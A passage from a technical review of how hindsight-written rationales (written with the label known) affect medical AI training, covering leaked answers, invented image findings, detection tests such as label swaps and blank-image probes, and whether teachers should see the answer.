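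The student copied the phrase without having the information behind it. On 2,000 new cases, 33.9% of its outputs contained such a phrase. The phrase named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those outputs, and the student gave that wrong disease as its diagnosis 74.5% of the time. Overall, 22.5% of its outputs cited a false ground truth and repeated it as the diagnosis. The mixture formula predicts this behavior, since it describes a student that guesses a label and then writes like a teacher who had been told that label.

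Singh and colleagues trained a second student on the same rationales after a text filter removed the phrases. In the nemaline myopathy example, the filter deleted the sentence containing "ground truth" but left everything else, including the statement that the signs were classic for the disease.

| Model, tested without the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 6.9% |
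| Teacher | 15.5% |
| Student, unfiltered rationales | 17.2% |
| Student, filtered rationales | 19.6% |

The filtered student beat both the teacher and the unfiltered student, and only three of its 2,000 outputs contained the phrase. The unfiltered student's small lead over the teacher could easily be due to chance (p = 0.129).

When the unfiltered student used the phrase with a wrong disease, it was right in only 2.6% of cases. The filtered student, which did not use the phrase, got 10.6% of the same cases right, and the teacher got 9.6%. Using the phrase therefore lowered accuracy in these cases by an estimated 8 percentage points or so. The unfiltered student was right in 20.5% of the cases where it did not use the phrase, but that difference of about 18 points is a less fair estimate of the phrase's effect because those cases were easier.

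The filtered student gained most in the 604 cases where the unfiltered student cited a wrong disease, getting 48 more of them right. It got 20 fewer right among the 74 cases where the unfiltered student cited the correct disease, and 19 more right among the remaining 1,322. Singh and colleagues warn that the cases are grouped by what the unfiltered student wrote, so the phrase may not have caused these differences.

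The filter also changed how much doubt the student expressed. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "could be" appeared 4.5 times per response in the unfiltered student's reasoning and 2.1 times in the filtered student's. The teacher used them 4.1 times when working without the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues suggest that the teacher's own reasoning sometimes conflicted with the label in the raw rationales, and that deleting mentions of the label also removed the hesitation that came with the conflict. The filtered student expressed about half as much doubt as the teacher, although four out of five of its diagnoses were wrong. It also used fewer confident phrases, such as "this is clearly" (0.51 per response against the teacher's 0.67).

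Singh and colleagues list several further limits:

- Their search for the phrase covers only one family of wordings, so 33.9% is a minimum.
- The filtered student's advantage comes from diseases with many training cases. For the rarest quarter, with a median of seven, the teacher was 1.6 points ahead.
- They trained each student only once, and they cannot tell whether the students learned medicine or mainly the expected format.
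- A simple search program that matched each new case to the most similar training case by its words scored 39.4%, twice as high as the best model.

The last item suggests that the histories contain words that nearly reveal the disease. This is less surprising because people who write case reports already know the diagnosis. Such wording also makes the accuracy figures a poor measure of diagnostic skill, though Singh and colleagues consider the ranking of the models more reliable.

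Both students learned from a teacher that had the diagnosis, so the comparison measures only the harm from one visible symptom of hindsight, the phrase itself. The filtered rationales may still contain facts that the teacher selected to suit the diagnosis. Measuring the harm from those facts would require a student trained on rationales written without the diagnosis.

### Gains on images

Training on hindsight-written rationales can improve a model that reads images. Dukre and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, one to give only the box around the right region and the other to write a rationale before the box. The rationales came from their MedChain collection, whose writers had the correct box from the start. They tested both copies on 9,630 questions about series of medical images.

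Their main measure is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Scores run from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. The average rose from 71.4 to 75.0 with rationales, a gain of 3.56 points (95% confidence interval 3.13 to 4.00). The effect varied widely between tasks (first column below). The other two columns give the results when Dukre and colleagues interfered with the trained model's reasoning.

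| Task | Effect of training with rationales | Effect of forcing an immediate answer | Effect of substituting a rationale from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a change between aligned scans | +16.1 | −0.7 | −17.7 |
| Find a change between unaligned scans | +14.7 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Follow a structure through several images | +6.5 | −9.5 | −18.0 |
| Match a region across types or planes of scan | +2.6 | −2.0 | −17.6 |
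| Find a structure or lesion shown in a separate crop | +1.6 | −1.2 | −5.5 |
| Match a region across views | −2.2 | −4.3 | −14.5 |
| Locate a patch of an image | −2.5 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| Find a region from a description | −3.2 | −3.3 | −12.8 |
| All questions | +3.6 | −2.9 | −12.2 |

The largest gains were on tasks that require comparing images, which are the closest to derivation. The tasks that lost accuracy mostly involve matching an appearance or a phrase to a region. Matching across views also lost accuracy even though it requires comparison, and Dukre and colleagues have no explanation for this. On the patch-locating task, both models found the right place in 99.7% of cases, so the drop there reflects slightly looser boxes.

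The gains on the two change-detection tasks may be inflated because the comparison model, trained only on boxes, was weak on them, as Dukre and colleagues acknowledge. It scored about 67 on each, while MedSeq-Grounder, an earlier and larger model that also learned without rationales, scored about 83 on both. The model trained with rationales scored 82.9 and 81.3, roughly matching MedSeq-Grounder. The box-only and rationale training runs also differed in batch size, optimizer implementation and how the researchers chose the final version, and the researchers did each run only once.

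They also continued to train MedSeq-Grounder with rationales, which raised its average from 72.6 to 75.7. This makes it less likely that the whole benefit comes from a weak comparison. But they did not give MedSeq-Grounder the same amount of extra training without rationales, so the extra training alone could explain some or all of the rise.

MedChain wrote its rationales with the box already known, so a model trained on them could learn to write a plausible rationale and then place the box without using it. The last column of the table is evidence against this. When Dukre and colleagues replaced the model's own rationale with one from a different task, the average fell by 12.2 points, so the text before the box affects where the model puts it. The text may still not be a faithful account of how the model finds the region. A rationale from a different task is also an unusual input, and it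 might confuse a model that normally makes little use of its own rationale. Replacing a single finding with a false one would be a more precise test.

The middle column shows that on the two change-detection tasks, the model did almost as well when it had to give the box immediately, even though these tasks gained most from training with rationales. Dukre and colleagues suggest that training on the rationales may have improved how the model represents the images, without the rationales being necessary when it answers. If so, the result differs from mathematics, where the student needs written steps to reach a hard answer. Alternatively, the benefit of training may look larger than it is because the comparison model is weak.

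None of this shows whether hindsight helped or hurt, because Dukre and colleagues did not train a student on answer-blind rationales. They gave the writers the box so that no rationale would argue for the wrong region, and they suggest answer-blind rationales with a correctness filter as a future improvement. Their 3.56-point effect and Lee and colleagues' 16.2-point effect can both occur, because the first compares hindsight-written rationales with no rationales and the second compares them with answer-blind ones.

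Another of Lee and colleagues' models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before training. Training on hindsight-written rationales raised its score to 82.4%, while training on answer-blind rationales for the same problems raised it to 89.7%, a difference of 7.3 points. A developer who compared only the scores before and after hindsight training would have reported a success and missed this shortfall. MedChain's gain may or may not hide a similar one.

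In a second stage of training, Dukre and colleagues had their student model practice without the answer. It wrote eight responses to each question and received a reward for boxes that overlapped the correct one. If the model had learned a seriously harmful habit from the hindsight-written rationales, this practice might have corrected it and raised the model's score. The average rose by only 0.37 points. This is weak evidence that the rationales did little harm, because reward training can fail for other reasons. For example, the reward did not depend on recognizing the right structure, and accuracy at finding a structure from a separate crop fell by 4.6 points.

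### Better answers with worse reasons

A rise in accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of a student model's rationales. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked the individual steps of a student's reasoning on text-only questions from US medical licensing exams. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 rationales from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested it on 1,273 new questions.

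Training on these rationales improved the student model on the usual measures. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one response per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% when the most common of 64 responses was taken as the answer. Agreement among the responses also became a better guide to whether that answer was right.

Jiang and colleagues then split one response per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately for factual errors, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. The share of steps flagged as wrong rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after. In the teacher's own rationales for these questions, the share was 17.3%, so the student had not simply copied its teacher's mistakes. In one example, the student reached the correct answer but confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

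The exact rates depend on the judge, and a step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false. But two clinical experts found a similar pattern when they rated a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written each one. In estimates weighted to reflect all eligible steps, the share rated wrong rose from 22.8% to 35.8% for one expert and from 23.7% to 36.6% for the other.

This deterioration mostly doesn't count against hindsight, because most of it came from rationales that the teacher model wrote without being given the answer. Jiang and colleagues first had the model attempt each question this way and kept the rationales that reached the correct option. They gave it the answer only for questions it kept getting wrong, so only 870 of the 20,356 rationales (4.3%) were written in hindsight.

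The few hindsight-written rationales may still have done disproportionate harm. Jiang and colleagues trained another student without them and checked it on 500 questions. Flagged steps per question rose by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the original student on the same questions. Removing 4.3% of the examples removed about a quarter of the increase. However, those examples also covered the questions that the teacher found hardest, and explanations of very hard questions might mislead a small student no matter who writes them. The share of hindsight-written rationales also can't explain why a weaker teacher did less damage. That teacher's share was larger, at 11.0%, but its student's error rate rose only to 41.1%.

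The student did not pick up the answer-first habit that Lee and colleagues found, as one would expect if so few of its training examples were written with the answer already known. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability the student assigned to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning. That probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after training, and the student settled on its answer slightly later.

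Their explanation for the better answers fits the earlier distinction between selecting an answer and deriving one. Training turned 159 questions from wrong to right in the vote of 64 responses. In 123 of them, the correct option had been the second most common choice before training, so a small shift was enough to put it first. But a rationale contains many medical claims that aren't tested by choosing an option, and the student had learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right.

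Filtering for correct answers would not remove these errors, because the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training. The student also used about as many cautious words as before, so a reader would not notice a change in tone.

The effect was smaller in larger student models, with the share of flagged steps rising from 22.8% to 30.6% in a model with 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, instead improved in both accuracy and reasoning. On grade-school science questions, where the explanation is short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate barely changed.

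Rationales about images seem at least as prone to this problem as exam answers. A model can correctly answer "pneumonia" while wrongly stating that the diaphragm is blurred or the left lung is clear, and it can draw a correct box even if the comparison it gives as the reason is wrong. Dukre and colleagues scored the boxes their student models drew and had an expert review the training rationales, but they did not report how often the trained models described something that the images do not show.

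## How can leaked answers and invented findings be detected?

A developer can search the text of a whole dataset in minutes for signs that the writer knew the label. Checking whether an image shows what its rationale describes takes longer, because a person or a model has to examine the image, and a specialist may need several minutes for each one.

### Searching the text

The simplest test is to search for phrases that show the writer knew the label, such as "ground truth", "the given diagnosis" or "within the box". This catches explicit leaks but misses phrases that aren't on the search list. A few of the Med-Agentic rationales still contained hindsight phrasing after such a filter. The number of matches is therefore a lower bound on the number of leaks, and it doesn't show how many rationales contain findings that the writer chose to suit the label.

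The number of matches is a lower bound only if the matches are real leaks. Many medical images carry arrows, circles or printed text, which a writer who hadn't seen the label would mention too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical image datasets in *MedQA-MM* and found 856 strong candidates for images in which a drawn mark hints at the answer. A rationale that refers to "the marked area" may just describe an arrow, so a person should read a sample of the matches before anyone reports the count.

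Searching for the label itself is harder to interpret, because a sound rationale may also contain it. Lee and colleagues tested this on computer programs, where the label is a reference solution, by searching each rationale for a word-for-word fragment of that solution. They found one in 92.1% of the rationales whose writer had seen the solution, but also in 12.2% of the answer-blind ones, presumably because two correct programs for the same task often share a line. The answer-blind rate is the match rate to expect without leakage. It would be far higher for a diagnosis, since almost any rationale that concludes "pneumonia" has to use the word.

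### Where the answer first appears

A writer who works from the evidence tends to name the answer later than one who already has it. Lee and colleagues used this difference to screen teacher models before training any student. The developer has a candidate teacher write rationales for a sample of questions twice, with and without the answer in its prompt. The developer then measures the answer-first rate (AFR) of both sets and takes the difference:

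$$\Delta\text{AFR} = \text{AFR}_{\text{answer shown}} - \text{AFR}_{\text{answer-blind}}$$

Lee and colleagues compared this rise in eight models with how much mathematics accuracy each model lost when trained on its own hindsight-written rationales instead of its answer-blind ones.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate when shown the answer | Accuracy lost by training on hindsight-written rationales |
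|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 29.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.96, and each extra point in the first goes with roughly one point of lost accuracy. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they tested the trained students. They expected Llama-Nemotron-8B to lose 17.4 points and measured a loss of 17.6. Their least accurate prediction was for Qwen3-1.7B, which they expected to lose 24.4 points but which lost 29.8. Models that were more accurate to begin with also tended to lose more, but the correlation was still 0.91 after controlling for initial accuracy.

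The correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had by far the largest rise, at 45.5 points. Both of its trained copies then scored below 5%, including the one trained on answer-blind rationales, so Lee and colleagues could not use the result, and the fit can't be relied on for rises that large.

The screen can rate a teacher and its instructions but can't identify individual faulty rationales, since more than a quarter of those Qwen3-8B wrote without seeing the answer also gave the answer early. It also misses rationales written with hindsight that still put the reasoning before the answer, and such rationales lowered a student's accuracy too. This gap is serious for medical images because an instruction to begin with observations, like the one in MedAD-R1, would lower the answer-first rate even if the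 writer picked every observation to fit the label.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming, and it would need changes to work on images. The closing text of a Med-Agentic rationale has about 40 words, so its first fifth is only about eight words. If "pneumonia" appears early, it may only repeat the question, so the software would have to recognize when the writer commits to an answer. The developer would also have to measure again how much accuracy falls with each one-point rise.

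### Predicting the label from the rationale

A developer can also remove the final answer from a rationale, hide the image, and have a separate model guess the label from the remaining text. If the model often guesses correctly, that doesn't show whether the answer leaked, because a good rationale also makes the label easy to guess. For example, "consolidation with air bronchograms and normal lung volume" points to pneumonia because those findings are evidence of pneumonia.

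*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test whether an explanation helps one model, the observer, predict another model's answer on a text task. The observer could score well just by reading the answer off the explanation, so the method splits the explanations by whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. It then measures the benefit in each group and gives both groups equal weight. Applied to a training dataset, the method would use the label in place of the model's answer.

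Let $x_i$ be the image and question, $r_i$ the rationale and $y_i$ the label. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts $y_i$ from $r_i$ alone and 0 if it does not, and let $n_k$ be the number of rationales in each group. The benefit in a group is

$$G_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \Big( \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i, r_i) = y_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i] \Big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the observer's prediction and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(G_0 + G_1)$.

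Two hypothetical datasets contain 100 rationales each. The writer of dataset A often hints at the label, while the writer of dataset B mostly describes evidence.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales that give the label away on their own | 90 | 50 |
| Correct in that group: image only, then image and rationale | 63, then 90 | 35, then 45 |
| Benefit in that group | 30 points | 20 points |
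| Other rationales | 10 | 50 |
| Correct in that group: image only, then image and rationale | 5, then 5 | 25, then 35 |
| Benefit in that group | 0 points | 20 points |
| Overall benefit without adjustment | 27 points | 20 points |
| Leakage-adjusted score | 15 points | 20 points |

Dataset A looks better without the adjustment. Its whole benefit comes from rationales that give the label away, so its score falls by almost half when the other ten, as a group, get equal weight. A weakness of this method is that half the score depends on a handful of unusual examples when nearly all rationales point to the label, as they should in a good dataset.

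Later work tried to measure the new information in a rationale more directly. *REV* (2023) compares each rationale with a baseline that only restates the question and answer, and counts only the information the rationale adds. *RORA* (2024) uses a small model to find wording that makes the label easy to guess, then trains the observer not to depend on that wording. Both handle restated answers better than a simple prediction test does.

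Neither method measures whether a finding is true. If a writer invents air bronchograms for an X-ray labeled "pneumonia", the invented finding helps the observer reach the label and adds information that was not in the question, so it would score well as evidence. The methods are therefore nearly useless for detecting unsupported findings, though they do help detect disguised mentions of the label.

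The observer also needs the question and the answer options in its starting information, because models can often guess the answer from these alone. Wang and colleagues gave a panel of models the six datasets' questions and options without any images. The models answered 53.96% correctly, compared with 62.63% when they had the images. With only the options, they answered 29.71% correctly. The right option was often longer or more specific than the others, which gave the models a clue. When Wang and colleagues edited the options in 306 such questions to remove this clue, accuracy fell by 6.58 points. An observer given only the rationale could seem to learn the diagnosis from its medical content when the text merely echoes the most detailed option.

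### Giving the writer a wrong label

Changing the label is a more direct way to see its effect. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only questions that had a fixed set of options. They normally gave the teacher model the correct answer, but for this test they gave it a randomly chosen wrong one. They let the teacher write its full reasoning, then counted how often its final answer matched the wrong one.

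The teacher followed the wrong answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. Some matches would occur by chance. If a model is right with probability $a$, and its errors spread evenly over the other $C - 1$ options, it lands on any particular wrong option with probability

$$\frac{1 - a}{C - 1}.$$

For this teacher, that comes to about 13% in science and 14% in biology. Ma and colleagues also tested a teacher that had learned each task beforehand but received no answer. It matched the wrong answer 15.9% of the time in science and 12.5% in biology, but because it had not seen that answer, these results only confirm the level of chance. In one of their examples, the right answer was C, but the teacher given A wrote that A was correct and that this ruled out the other options.

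With so few questions, the true rate for science could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. The teacher also seems to have been a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that answered only 29.3% of the science questions correctly on its own, hardly better than guessing among four options. Such a weak model may be more likely to accept an answer given in its instructions. A stronger model might reject the wrong answer more often, or it might justify it more convincingly. The count covers only final answers, so it doesn't capture what the teacher invented in its reasoning.

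On images, the test could examine the findings as well as the conclusion. A developer would choose images whose diagnosis is well established, so that the wrong label is certainly wrong, and use wrong labels that a doctor might seriously consider, such as a collapsed lung in place of pneumonia. The writer would produce rationales for the same image with the right label, the wrong label and no label. When the label is a box, the developer could move it to healthy tissue on the other side of the body.

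The developer can first count how many rationales support the wrong label, then how many of those pass the developer's own filters. The second count shows whether the whole process would let a labeling error through. MedAD-R1's writer was allowed to report that an image contradicts the answer, and this test would show how often it does so. At MedChain's 49 seconds of computing time per rationale, a thousand wrong-label rationales would take only about 14 GPU-hours. The developer must keep them out of the training data.

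The findings themselves give the most useful comparison. Suppose the developer assigns one of the two labels to each image at random. A description $d$ that depends only on the image $x$ can't depend on the assigned label $\tilde{y}$:

$$p(d \mid x, \tilde{y}) = p(d \mid x).$$

If a writer describes the same images under two different labels, any systematic difference between the descriptions must come from the label. For example, if the writer reports air bronchograms in 60% of a set of X-rays when told "pneumonia" and in 15% of the same X-rays when told "collapsed lung", the label accounts for the difference of 45 percentage points. Repeating the run with an unchanged label would show how much the descriptions vary anyway.

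This comparison solves the problem with predicting a label from a rationale, because good evidence in the image can't explain why the findings predict a random label. It doesn't show which version of the description is right, since the correct diagnosis can help a reader notice something real, as it did for the students and experts who looked at photographs of patients. A specialist has to decide that, but only needs to check the findings that changed. Even a writer that rejects every wrong label may invent a few textbook signs when the label is right.

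### Taking the image away

A tester can also change the image and keep the label the same. If a model describes the same finding when the image is blank, belongs to another patient or has the relevant area covered, the finding can't have come from the image. Developers can run this test on a model that is given the label and writes a rationale, to see how much it can write from the label alone. The published experiments tested models that answer questions without being given a label.

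Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. Other researchers had trained two of them further with rewards for correct answers to medical questions, one on text alone and the other with images. Each version answered 400 questions from four medical datasets three times, once with the correct image, once with a plain gray rectangle and once with an image from another question. Software looked for words used to report an observation, such as "visible" or "irregular", and ignored phrases that only repeated the question.

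| Version of the model | Correct with the right image | Responses that claim to observe something | Responses that claim this but keep the same answer with another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained on text-only questions | 56.2% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained on questions with images | 58.8% | 70% | 43% |

The last column gives a share of all responses. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 61% of the responses that claimed an observation. The version trained with images was the most accurate and changed its answers least often when the image changed.

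Zafar and colleagues took a question about whether the liver was normal in an abdominal CT scan and replaced the scan with a chest X-ray. The model trained with images responded that the question couldn't be answered from this kind of image. The model trained on text also wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but then described the liver as normal in size and shape.

Zafar and colleagues compared only the answers and did not check whether the described finding reappeared, so these percentages don't measure how often findings were invented. A perfect reader would often give the same answer for two patients, for instance if both have a normal liver. On yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, that would happen about half the time. This may partly explain why the share was lowest, at 40% to 48%, on PMC-VQA, a multiple-choice dataset. A model can also change its answer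 and invent the findings for both images, and the percentages would not include those inventions. Comparing the findings one by one would avoid both problems, and the responses needed to do this already exist.

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* tested models on 60 Italian medical exam questions, chosen by hand because they seemed to need an image. The researchers ran each question ten times with the image and ten times with a blank one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell only from 83.7% to 81.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 82.8% to 77.2%, and GPT-5-mini's from 88.0% to 79.5%. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer without an image, which is safer behavior. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

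The written explanations revealed more than the scores. One question concerned round shadows on a chest X-ray that were electrodes stuck to the patient's skin. Given a blank image instead, GPT-5-mini still chose the right answer and explained that the shadows were superficial and regularly spaced. In another case, Gemini incorrectly described the brightness of fluid in two brain scans it had not been given, and chose the wrong answer. The experiment shows that these models can invent findings, but the researchers did not count how often this happened.

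Accuracy alone is a poor measure in these tests when the text of a question gives away the answer. Wang and colleagues compiled 1,000 questions that are harder to answer from the text alone. Without images, the models got only 5.21% of them right. This is well below what random guessing would normally achieve, probably because they chose questions partly for how much they depend on the image. Questions chosen this way are better suited to an image test, but an invented finding is a fault even when the question is easy.

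A model may also react to a blank rectangle because it is an unusual input. Another patient's image is a more natural substitute. Covering only the lesion, as in the test on skin photographs, is the most precise option, but it requires a mask or box for every lesion, and a model may infer from the patch that something was there.

### Comparing findings with annotations

When a dataset has lesion outlines, software can extract the findings from a rationale and check each one against the outlines. Deng and colleagues counted invented microaneurysms in rationales for retinal photographs this way. Of the automatic tests, this comes closest to measuring unsupported findings directly, and it also reveals lesions that the rationale leaves out.

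Checking a rationale against image annotations works only for what the annotators marked. A box around a lung nodule confirms that something is there but doesn't show whether its edge is smooth or spiky. An unmarked area may be healthy, or it may contain a second disease that nobody was asked to mark. Hospital reports cover more findings, but radiologists don't list every normal structure, so a finding missing from the report may still be in the image. Software that treats every unmarked or unreported finding as absent would reject some correct descriptions.

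The annotation used to check a rationale also has to be independent of the information the writer had. Every rationale in MedChain ends with the right box because the writer was given that box, so checking the coordinates tests only whether the writer copied them correctly. Checking a rationale against a figure caption has the same problem if the writer worked from that caption, because invented details that the caption mentions will pass.

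Few datasets have outlines for every finding, but a written reference can take their place. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-Plus to write a three-part reference for each of 7,031 medical image questions, covering what the image shows, the medical knowledge the question requires, and how the two lead to the answer. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, then compared the reasoning of 11 other models with these references. Before judging a later part, Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier parts with the reference text so that one early mistake wouldn't count several times.

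All 11 models made the most errors when describing the image. The judge found a visual error in 25.8% of cases for the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, and in 65.9% for the worst, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Errors in medical knowledge ranged from 4.0% to 45.5%, and errors in the final reasoning from 2.3% to 30.5%. A reviewer who reads the argument without checking the image would therefore miss the most common kind of error.

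The rates are reliable only if the references are accurate. Yang and colleagues kept a reference if it was complete and supported the correct answer, but such a reference can still misdescribe the image. If Qwen3.5-Plus described a lesion that wasn't there, a model that correctly left it out could be marked wrong. Qwen3.5-Plus apparently wrote the references without seeing the answer, so any errors in them probably come from ordinary misreading of the images, not from hindsight.

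### Model judges

Asking a vision-language model whether an image supports a statement requires no outlines or specialist, but the model may read images as badly as the statement's writer. *Med-StepBench* measured this with scans of cancer patients that combine CT with PET, which uses a radioactive tracer to show active tissue. The researchers made false versions of true statements from the hospital reports, for example by naming the wrong organ or disease or by changing a lesion's size. The models judging the statements had to spot the false ones, with or without a plausible rationale.

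| Judge | False statements caught with no rationale | With a rationale by a language model | With a rationale by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

All five judges caught fewer false statements when given a clinician's rationale, although the change for MedM-VL 2D was tiny. The researchers suggest that these rationales were persuasive because they resemble the medical writing in the models' training data. Rationales written by a language model did not consistently reduce the number of false statements caught, so a developer can't assume that a judge robust to one writer's style will be robust to another's.

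The high figures in the first column are misleading because only about half of the flagged statements were false. If half of all the statements were false, as in the benchmark's lesion-feature and diagnosis sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro must also have flagged 88% of the true ones.

The judges' performance also depended on the kind of statement. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models almost always recognized when a statement named an organ from the wrong part of the body. Their F1 score, which combines the share of false statements caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. For lesion features and diagnoses in English, they scored between 0.61 and 0.73, while a judge that called every statement false would score 0.67. These models could catch a rationale that describes kidneys in a head scan, but they would be little help in detecting invented air bronchograms.

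These results suggest giving a judge one finding at a time, without the diagnosis or the argument around it. The developer should also mix in findings known to be true or false, and report how often the judge is right about each kind. Newer models may do much better, and this check is a quick way to find out.

### Expert review

The expert who reviewed MedChain rationales for Dukre and colleagues accepted 1,965 of 2,000. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate, 97.6% to 98.7%, accounts only for chance variation in which rationales were sampled, not for errors the expert missed. Dukre and colleagues acknowledge that their records lack the expert's specialty, the types of error, and a second reviewer's judgments for comparison.

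The expert had to judge whether each rationale matched the intended target, so presumably saw the correct box and was therefore open to visual hindsight bias, much like Littlefair's informed radiologists. If a rationale describes an irregular edge because the box was already labeled as a tumor, a reviewer who knows the label may also see an irregular edge. The reviewer's agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, because the rationale and the review both started from the same label.

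The error rate implied by the 35 rejections depends on the share of faulty rationales that the expert noticed. If the expert noticed all of them, 1.75% of the rationales were faulty. If the expert noticed only one in ten, 17.5% were. Developers can estimate the share a reviewer notices by planting errors in some rationales, such as a switch from left to right or a lesion that an outline rules out, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

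Developers can also control what the reviewer knows. A specialist could first see the image with a list of separate findings and no diagnosis, and mark each finding as present, absent or impossible to tell. The list should include some findings from rationales for other diagnoses, so that it doesn't reveal the label. The specialist would read the full rationale and judge the argument only after marking the findings. A second specialist should do the same independently, because radiologists disagree about conditions such as pneumonia. This takes more time per image than a single verdict on plausibility. A developer with a limited budget could ask specialists to review only the findings that changed when the writer received a different label.

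## Should the writer see the answer, and which repairs work?

Developers who find leaked answers or invented findings in their rationales can delete the worst examples, but new rationales will have the same faults unless the developers change how the writer works. They can hide the label from the writer, or leave it visible and change what the writer does with it.

### The case for showing the answer

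Dukre and colleagues deliberately gave the correct box to both models that wrote MedChain's rationales. A model without the box could pick the wrong region and defend it convincingly, and a student model trained on such text might learn to "reason fluently toward wrong answers". They accept the risk that the reasoning is a justification after the fact in return for rationales that always concern the right region.

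A correctness filter would also remove rationales that support the wrong region, but on this task it might leave very few. In the main comparison, the most accurate model with no training on such questions got 11.4% of its boxes roughly right, meaning that the predicted and correct boxes overlapped on at least half of the total area they covered. Some models scored badly partly because they gave coordinates on a different scale, but correcting for this raised a 27-billion-parameter model only from 1.6% to 7.6%. The largest model tested had 78 billion parameters, so MedChain's 397-billion-parameter writer might have done better. If it had succeeded 11% of the time with one attempt per question and without seeing the answer, the filter would have discarded about nine examples in ten.

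Writing rationales without seeing the answer became much more practical once Dukre and colleagues had trained a student on the hindsight-written ones. Their four-billion-parameter student got 82.4% of the test boxes roughly right. They also gave it eight attempts at each of 128 training questions from the four hardest tasks. A single attempt succeeded 67.7% of the time, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 84.4% of the questions. A developer could therefore use hindsight-written rationales to train a model to do the task, then have that model write new rationales without the box. The new rationales would probably share some features of the old ones, such as the compulsory moment of self-doubt.

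Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for mathematics in *HEAL*. They tested a 32-billion-parameter teacher on a 2025 competition exam, and it failed about 13% of the problems in all 64 attempts. In medicine, a correctness filter would remove the images that the teacher always gets wrong, including some of rare diseases and faint early signs, so the student would learn mostly from typical cases.

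An informed writer can keep those images in the dataset, but its descriptions of them may be the least reliable. The label is likely to influence the writer most when the image gives the least information, as it did with the radiologists.

### The case for hiding it and filtering

A blind writer gives the developer a second opinion on every label. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays labeled yes or no for pneumonia, 100 of the labels are wrong. A blind writer answers correctly for 80% of the images, and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels.

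The writer agrees with 720 of the 900 correct labels. It agrees with a wrong label only when it makes the same mistake itself, which happens 20 times. The filter therefore keeps 740 rationales, and 20 of them, or 2.7%, defend a wrong label. A writer that sees the labels and always complies produces 1,000 rationales, and 10% of them defend a wrong label. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels and $a$ the blind writer's accuracy, the share of wrong labels after the filter is

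$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)a}.$$

The filter discards 260 images. In 180 of them, the label is correct and the writer misread the image. The other 80 (31%) have wrong labels, so the discarded images are still worth rechecking. A specialist will find about three times as many labeling errors among them as in a random sample of the same size.

Developers usually allow several attempts per image, which keeps more images but weakens the protection. The table continues the example, assuming that attempts are independent and that the developer keeps an image if any attempt matches its label.

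| Attempts per image | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 96% | 6.2% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 10.0% |

With 30 attempts per image, a writer who can't see the label ends up justifying nearly every wrong label, as a writer who can see it would. Real attempts on the same image resemble each other, so in practice the protection from hiding the label would weaken more slowly as attempts increase. A developer can avoid most of the problem by keeping an image only if more than half of its attempts match the label.

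This holds only if the writer's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. If the writer agreed with wrong labels 80% of the time, as often as it agrees with correct ones, the share of wrong labels would still be 10% after filtering.

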